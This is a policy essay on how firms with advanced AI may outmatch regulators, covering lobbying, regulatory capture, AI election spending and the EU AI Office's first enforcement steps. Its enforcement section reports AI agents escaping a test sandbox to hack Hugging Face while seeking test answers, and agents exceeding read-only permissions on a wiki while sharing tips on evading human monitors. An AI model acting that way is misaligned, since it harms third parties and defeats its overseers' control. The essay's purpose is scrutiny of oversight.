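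Firms have advantages too. Most can adopt new tools without the procurement rules and caution that slow down public bodies. They can also study the law in public while keeping their own plans private. A legislature may finish a bill using the best model available, and firms may search it for loopholes with newer models a few months later. A great deal of older law works partly because looking for gaps in it has never been worth a lawyer's time. If searching becomes nearly free, many of those gaps will matter for the first time.

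A firm also needs only one loophole, while the drafters have to close them all. Suppose a draft has 40 loopholes and the drafters' AI finds 95% of them, leaving two. If a firm has an even chance of finding each of those, it has a 75% chance of finding at least one, and other firms can then use the same loophole. The drafters' search would still be worthwhile if the most valuable loopholes tend to turn up first, as they did in SocioHack.

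The state could probably still enforce a few important laws against firms with advanced AI, if it prepared and had models about as good as theirs. Enforcing the whole of the law would be much harder. The hardest firm to regulate would be a frontier AI developer, which can use its own product to find loopholes in the rules that govern it and may keep its best model from everyone else. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on agencies' own use of AI.

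Some people conclude that lawmakers should rely more on standards, because a firm can't search a text for gaps if the text only states a purpose. This would help with loopholes, but honest firms would find it harder to know what the law requires. Standards also work best for rare cases. If hundreds of firms each use a different AI-designed arrangement, judges will have to consider every one on its merits while the firms keep using them.

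Standards also leave more to argue about in court, where a firm with better legal AI has an advantage too. Choosing standards over rules would therefore shift the contest from drafting to litigation, and which one the state is likelier to win may vary by field, depending on whether its drafters or its litigators are further behind. This shift may not last. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in 2003 that rules and standards tend to converge, as judges make exceptions to rules and develop detailed tests for applying standards. A firm's AI can search those tests for loopholes as well.

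## Records and experiments on lobbying

A firm that can influence the rules has less need to look for loopholes in them. Its lobbyists keep working after a law passes, because officials still have to decide how much to spend on enforcing it, when it takes effect and what its terms mean. Few people outside the industry follow those decisions.

### How lobbying weakens a law after it passes

A firm can lobby to cut its regulator's budget. In the contest model, the fine deterred a €200 million breach by a firm with a 3 to 1 advantage over its regulator. If lobbyists persuade the legislature to halve the regulator's budget, the advantage becomes 6 to 1. The regulator then wins one case in seven, the expected fine falls to about €171 million, and the breach becomes profitable. Legislators can also restrict how an agency uses its money, as Congress did after the IRS hired trial lawyers for its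 audit of Microsoft.

Appointments matter because the head of an agency chooses which cases to bring. While a law is delayed, regulators have nothing to enforce. A narrow definition can exempt a company altogether, for instance if a law covers only AI models above a certain size and lobbyists get the threshold raised. Many laws state a general duty and leave the details to technical standards, which committees write with a lot of help from industry engineers.

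In a federal country, firms can ask the national government to override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump, who wants minimal AI regulation, ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge stricter state laws in court. He also threatened to cut federal funding for states that keep such laws, according to Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would still have to win in court.

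Two studies of ordinary companies suggest that lobbying reduces enforcement. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2011) found that regulators were 38% less likely to detect fraud at American firms that lobbied, and that those firms' frauds went undetected for 117 days longer. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to act against banks that lobbied. These banks also took more risks and performed worse than other banks, which suggests that better behavior doesn't explain the difference. Firms that lobby may still differ in other ways, such as having better lawyers.

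### Why industries capture regulators

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the classic account of the theory, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation it wants and that this regulation operates "primarily for its benefit".

Capture happens because a few firms have a lot at stake while each member of the public has very little. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten firms €50 million each and would be worth €10 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain €1 billion and the firms would lose €500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each firm would pay up to €50 million to stop it, and hardly anyone would spend an evening defending €10. The economist Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that politicians also need votes, so an industry does best when the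 public is unlikely to notice what the policy costs.

Fast technical change could make capture more likely by making regulators depend even more on industry for advice. As *Law Proofing the Future* argues, even an official who understands the technology will not know how each company adjusts its systems in use, and whatever the official learns soon goes out of date. Companies can then recommend their own practices as a standard that suits them and that smaller rivals may find hard to meet.

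In his article, Gregory Dickinson opposes most new AI laws and uses regulatory capture as a reason to rely on general law and the courts instead. His reasoning is plausible, but it does not show that AI regulators are captured more often than others. Courts are also not a safe alternative if firms have better lawyers than the people suing them.

### Spending in Washington and Brussels

American companies have to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Except for Meta's, the figures below come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta's is an estimate from the quarterly figures in Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

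| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $13 million | Down 15% from the first quarter to the second |
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly three times the first half of 2025 |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly twice the first half of 2025 |

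OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. The 23% growth implies that they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their figures in Stan's article add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms, whose fees should already be in the companies' own totals.

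The EU's lobbying register is less precise, with companies giving yearly estimates. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, about a third more than in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million.

These are small sums for such companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), so either could easily afford to increase its lobbying tenfold. The federal totals also exclude lobbying of state governments and do not show what each company asked for. They combine Anthropic's spending in favour of stricter safety rules with other companies' spending against them, and include money spent on matters such as copyright and defence contracts.

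### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave far more to election groups than they spent on registered lobbying. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on such money, counts over $180 million in these contributions before the November 2026 elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

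The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money did not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

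| Contest | What the AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
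| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |

The New York primary was the most expensive of these fights. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future beat him while spending about half as much as the other side. His defeat may have frightened other legislators, but it did not replace him with an opponent of regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

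Win rates are a poor measure of what a committee's money achieved, because committees can back candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, boasted of winning about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

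It is hard to say how much the AI money helped or hurt. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the Republicans on these lists might have lost without the money. In South Carolina it may have hurt Graham, because her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local measures that night.

These defeats are consistent with capture theory. People notice a data centre being built near their homes, but very few notice a change in an agency's budget or the wording of a technical standard. An industry that does badly in elections can therefore still do well in the decisions that govern enforcement. Leading the Future also has just over $20 million left.

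### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act's rules apply in stages. The most extensive rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or welfare payments. The EU has postponed the date from which firms must comply with these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, it has postponed the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

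In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

Late preparation could also explain the delay. Diplo points out that the two standards bodies responsible for spelling out how firms could comply missed their 2025 deadline, and that many member states failed to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025. If the original date had stood, firms would have had to meet the rules without an agreed way of doing so. The Commission was also late with its guidance on which systems count as high-risk, but that deadline fell in February 2026, after it had proposed the delay.

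The missed deadlines seem to explain better than lobbying why there was any delay. The companies had also wanted to pause the rules for general-purpose models, but those kept their original schedule. Lobbying alone would not easily explain why only the rules for high-risk systems were delayed. The missing standards could, because they mattered mainly for those systems.

Lobbying may still have influenced how the Commission responded. The Act allows the Commission to write its own technical specifications when the standards bodies fail to deliver, but it chose to propose a delay instead. The two explanations also overlap, because industry helps to write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the responsible committee came from companies or consultancies, and Burnat and Davidson cite research describing such bodies as open to influence by AI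 vendors. Technical standards often take years, so this does not mean anyone slowed the work on purpose.

The delay did not require any firm to have better AI than its regulator. But AI could worsen the imbalance on such committees if companies use it to submit more drafts and objections than officials and volunteers from public-interest groups have time to read.

### Laws that passed anyway

The industry has also lost some important fights. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September California enacted SB 53, which requires frontier AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

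Some companies also lobby for regulation. Anthropic, for example, publicly supported SB 53. This is evidence against the idea that the industry always wants fewer rules, but weaker evidence against capture, because a law requiring developers to publish safety protocols requires little new work from a company that already does so. New York's law was weakened before it was final. The version the legislature passed allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, while the final one caps them at $3 million, a 90 percent cut in the maximum F, the penalty in Becker's model.

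Research on American lobbying in general has found only a weak link between spending and results. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money often did not win. One reason is that companies spend most when they feel threatened, so heavy spending can accompany defeats. Another is that well-funded groups often oppose each other, as the AI committees did.

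However, Baumgartner and colleagues also found that most attempts to change policy failed, whoever was behind them. That helps a firm that mainly wants to keep things as they are. If an agency already has too little money or expertise, the firm only has to block attempts to give it more.

### Lobbying done with AI

Everything so far concerns AI companies that lobby in the usual way, with people and money. Any company could also use AI to lobby, and there is much less evidence about that.

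John Nay ran an early test in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He gave an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of public companies, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. If the model answered yes, it drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor requesting changes. It judged relevance correctly 75.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering "no". But the previous version of the model scored 52.2%, and models have improved greatly since 2023. Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone.

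Officials seem to treat AI-written letters much like those written by people. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an older model. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails less often, but the difference was under two percentage points. However, a reply does not show that an email changed a legislator's vote.

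Companies could also flood an agency with comments. American agencies must usually invite public comments before adopting a rule, and firms were faking them before they had language models. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each.

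Language models make fake public comments cheaper to produce and more varied. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received on the proposal, and people in a follow-up survey could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the government, which removed them.

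In June 2025, a regional air quality board in southern California narrowly rejected limits on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the campaign had used an AI-powered platform called CiviClick, and that some of the supposed authors told the board's staff they had not written anything. This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that AI lobbying can affect a regulator, but board members might have voted the same way without the comments.

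Experiments on persuasion have mostly tested ordinary citizens. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, which were more often false than those of less persuasive models.

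It is unclear how far this applies to officials. They usually know more about the subject than members of the public, hear from several sides, and may stop trusting a lobbyist who gives them false information. But on a highly technical question, an official at an outmatched agency may be unable to check what a company's AI has written.

AI may do more to delay regulators than to persuade them. An American agency can largely ignore a million identical emails, but courts expect it to answer every significant objection to a proposed rule. If a company's AI produces 500 different technical objections and each takes an official four hours to answer, answering them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. The agency could use AI to draft the answers, but someone would still have to check them, because a company can ask a court to strike down the rule over a single bad answer.

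## The first attempts to enforce law against frontier AI developers

The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026. By December 6, the AI Office had questioned more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had not opened any or fined anyone. In the United States, nine states are suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused, and California has a law on frontier developers that has not yet been tested in court.

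### The AI Office's powers

From August 2025, providers had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models also had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks or AI acting outside human control. The Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later, so until then it could only ask providers to comply. In March 2026 an official said that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the summary that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). LaCasse reported that in May the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials, while OpenAI offered access to a new model of its own.

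Since August 2 the AI Office has been able to do four things, which WSGR Data Advisor (2026) and the European Commission both describe:

1. It can demand documents and information. A company that gives an incomplete answer risks a fine for that alone, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.
2. It can evaluate a model itself and demand the access it needs to do so.
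3. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.
4. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. (Some news reports mention fines of up to 7%, but those are for banned uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people.)

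The maximum fine is the same for breaking a safety duty as for hiding the documents that would prove the breach. A developer that expects its documents to prove a breach may therefore lose little by hiding them, unless the Commission fines it for both offences or can prove the concealment much more easily than the breach.

The AI Office would rather not use these powers. It calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it will turn to formal measures where those are not enough. Such discussions are a sensible way for a small office to get quick improvements from a willing company, but with an unwilling one they use up time in a market where models are replaced within months.

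### Who does the enforcing

Reports before August said the European AI Office had about 125 staff, the same figure that the European Commission's *European AI Office* page gave in May 2026. The page lists six units, most of which promote AI or its uses. Far fewer of the staff can examine a frontier model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people.

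The Commission's later figures are a little higher. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the end of July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Virkkunen's total may already have included some of them.

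The EU AI Office has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had well over 100 responsibilities but no head of safety or lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser and, according to MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, Matthieu Delescluse as head of the safety unit. A panel of 60 independent experts also helps the office. Pour Demain, a think tank that wants strict enforcement, still considers the planned staff inadequate. It recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit.

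National authorities play a smaller role in enforcing the law against frontier developers than their number suggests, because the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. National authorities handle most other AI systems. Some countries were far behind in setting up these authorities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that in June 2026 a Polish parliamentary committee had only just adopted a draft bill to create one, ten months after the deadline for naming it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that enforcement depends on governments giving these authorities enough resources, although the postponement of the high-risk rules has given them more time.

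### How Brussels heard about the summer's incidents

The AI Office's first real test came from an incident that happened before it had its powers. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several advanced models could hack in a test environment with restricted internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), they were looking for the answers to the test. LawAI notes that no human seems to have told them to do this. The attack involved about 1,200 agents and lasted five days.

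Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the details two days later, and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

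Critics complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog. Commission officials denied this on July 31, saying that both developers had told them about the incidents privately before they became public, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The complaint could still be partly right. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and OpenAI did so on July 21, and the officials did not say whether OpenAI had contacted them before the first announcement or only before the second.

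The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, made the stronger complaint that nearly everything known about the attack came from the company responsible for it. A second account existed only because Hugging Face had caught the intruders and gone to the police before anyone knew whose they were. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion.

Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, disclosed another incident. In May or June, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a wiki that German software developers used. The agents had permission only to read the site, but they got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Nightingale Collective, a research group, found that the agents were sharing answers and advice on how to escape their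 restrictions and hide from human monitors. It published its findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. Euronews (2026) reported that the company had known for weeks.

By September 7 the Commission had an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed it before or after the researchers published their own report. According to PYMNTS, the company said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is true of odd behaviour that harms nobody, but in November 2025 the Commission had published a template for reporting serious incidents.

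### From questionnaires to a possible investigation

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| August 24 | It sends requests for information to more than 30 companies |
| October | It sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents |
| November | It asks both companies for more details |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may open in December or January |

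Accounts of the first requests disagree about the date. Mätzler, who represents some of the providers that had to reply, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The later date of August 29 probably comes from a post Virkkunen wrote that weekend. The requests went out before then, because Borak (2026) had already reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

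The AI Office sent the questionnaires to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and asked mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models also got questions about their systemic-risk duties. Since the office wrote to so many companies at once, the letters did not mean that it suspected any particular one.

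The AI Office made its October requests after finding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies publicly. She said the office was asking about external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

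In November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission contacted both companies again. It asked how many such incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each developer had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of December 6, the European Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to a spokesperson (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings within weeks.

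If the Commission proceeds only against these two developers, companies that see their rivals investigated after disclosing incidents may disclose less themselves. Borak also mentions an incident with Meta's models, and The Brussels Times mentions one with Alibaba's. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has tried to reassure providers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That reassurance is limited, because the office can still use the report to decide what to investigate. But OpenAI's experience with the wiki suggests that staying silent is also risky when outsiders can see the agents' work.

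### Did the law cover the attack?

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

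Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents applied to the Hugging Face attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the attack was reportable, though similar incidents in future may not be. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the attack probably falls outside the duty, because the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market.

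The disagreement depends on two facts about the attack, the first of which is which model carried it out. OpenAI said that an internal research model it never released was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which Europeans could already buy, was also involved. The duty applied if a released model's involvement is enough, but it may not have if only the model chiefly responsible counts.

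The other question is where the test took place. The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and MLex (2026) explains that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. OpenAI can say that it ran a laboratory test that went wrong, while the Commission can say that the test ended up on another company's servers. The Commission's reading seems closer to the purpose of the exemption, which is to leave research alone as long as it affects no outsiders. But OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody plans an escape, and that a company should know in advance which rules govern its experiments. Apple is making much the same argument about fair warning at the Supreme Court.

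Bloomberg's sources suggested that, apart from any breach of the reporting duty, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then avoid arguing about whether the damage was serious, but the company could still invoke the exemption.

Both developers may also have a defence based on timing. The Hugging Face attack, the wiki takeover and Anthropic's breaches all took place before August 2. The duties already applied then, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaching them. The Commission may find it easier to act on what the companies did afterwards, such as how fully they answered its questions.

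The German wiki is an even harder case for the regulator. Nobody stole anything or demonstrated measurable harm, so it may not have been a serious incident by the Act's definition, even if the model was on the market. Yet thousands of agents ignored their restrictions and swapped tips on how to hide, which is the sort of warning a safety regulator would want. Under a definition based on harm, the AI Office learns of such behaviour only after it has hurt someone.

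### American states

The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI, though members of Congress have proposed several. States have filled some of the gap with lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

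These states have one advantage over the AI Office, which is that their first piece of evidence does not have to come from OpenAI. A family can often show a lawyer the conversation in question. The states can then ask a court to order the company to hand over what its staff wrote about the risk, as Epic did with Apple. Nobody needs to understand how the model works to compare those messages with the advertising. Causation will be much harder to prove, since OpenAI can argue that a person in crisis might have come to harm anyway. The suits are too recent for courts to have tested either side's case.

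These lawsuits also concern a product that millions of people use, and harm that its users or their families can see. Such a suit would have done little about a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory.

California's SB 53 was written for that problem. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a very small sum for OpenAI or Anthropic.

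The Hugging Face attack shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models did get around its controls, but lawyers could argue at length over whether they deceived the company and whether the risk was materially higher.

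The best-known complaint under SB 53 concerns a developer's duty to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No enforcement action seems to have followed this or any other complaint under SB 53.

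If the attorney general sued, the dispute would be about the meaning of a rule the defendant wrote. A developer can draft its framework loosely and amend it after a complaint. It would not need AI to find loopholes in its own text, although AI would help it choose wording that commits it to little.

### What an outside evaluator saw

Readers of published safety reports can miss a lot, as a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has shown. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section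 in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published report. These led it to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A second review, in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Using internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. METR said separately that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

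Anthropic may have a good reason for the redactions. Publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make everyone less safe, and SB 53 allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety. But a state cannot supervise a company that makes such redactions by reading what it publishes. In both reviews, the hidden evidence was more worrying than the published evidence. Two reviews of one developer do not establish a pattern. Anthropic let METR see the hidden evidence, and developers that show outsiders less could have larger gaps between what they publish and what they know.

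METR's access also depends on the developers' consent, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how secure such arrangements are. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

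An outsider cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs to stop employees from passing on secrets and might enforce such a rule honestly, but the effect on other employees could be much the same either way. The three researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Regulators have reason to care, because employees exposed Uber's Greyball program when the city's own staff could not.

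The law offers such employees only partial protection. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not mention outside evaluators. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI developers, but it is of little use to employees who do not trust it or who live where European employment law does not apply.

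### Powers, staff or information

The absence of a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic after four months is very weak evidence that the AI Office cannot enforce the law. The Federal Trade Commission took seven years to get from its first order against Facebook to a penalty. The AI Office's first steps do, however, give some idea of which obstacles are real.

The clearest gap in the office's powers is the research exemption. If the courts read it broadly, a developer could run its most capable models internally for months without the Act's duties applying to them. More staff would not solve this. For models on the market, the office's powers look strong as written, but the strongest are untested. The Commission says it has only sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents, so it has not yet tried to compel access to either company's models.

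The effect of the staff shortage is harder to judge. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it got its powers and had followed them up twice by November, which is quick for a public body. Reading the answers will strain its staff. If 30 companies each send 1,000 pages, every member of a 40-person safety unit has 750 pages to read. If AI makes it easy for the companies to send 10,000 pages each, that rises to 7,500. An office with its own AI could search all those pages, but it would still need engineers to decide which claims to check and to repeat the tests behind them.

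The best-documented gap between developers and regulators is in information. Hugging Face detected one attack, independent researchers exposed the wiki takeover, and METR learned of weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring from non-public material. The AI Office can now demand such material, which should help a good deal, but much of the law still relies on what developers declare about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil-society groups therefore ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on how much computing power a developer has used.

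The developer may not have the information either. Küsters argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning offers little practical protection, because spotting a problem in one record is much easier than flagging problems across millions. If OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing, a demand for documents would not have revealed it. In the Volkswagen and Boeing cases, by contrast, somebody inside the company knew the truth and kept it from the regulator.

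None of these cases was about a developer using superior AI against its regulator. The AI that broke out of OpenAI's test defeated OpenAI's own controls, which the company had an interest in preventing. The disputes that followed involved late disclosure, incomplete documents, redactions and arguments over the wording of an exemption, all of which occurred long before companies had AI. Either developer may have used its models to draft its answers to the Commission, but there is no public evidence that this gave it an advantage. Such an advantage might leave no evidence, because a well-drafted answer that omits unfavorable information looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

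## Legal designs that could offset a firm's advantage

So far the AI Office has struggled mostly because it needs information that only the developers have. Lawmakers can change who holds that information and who has to prove what. They have tried versions of five legal designs that do this in other industries, and a sixth is still mostly theoretical.

Three proposals in the US Congress use some of these designs. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

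| Proposal | Who would test the models | How far the government's powers go | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private verifiers | It could block a model but would set no binding safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan's new version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Developers would need its approval before each release | Sen. Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3 |
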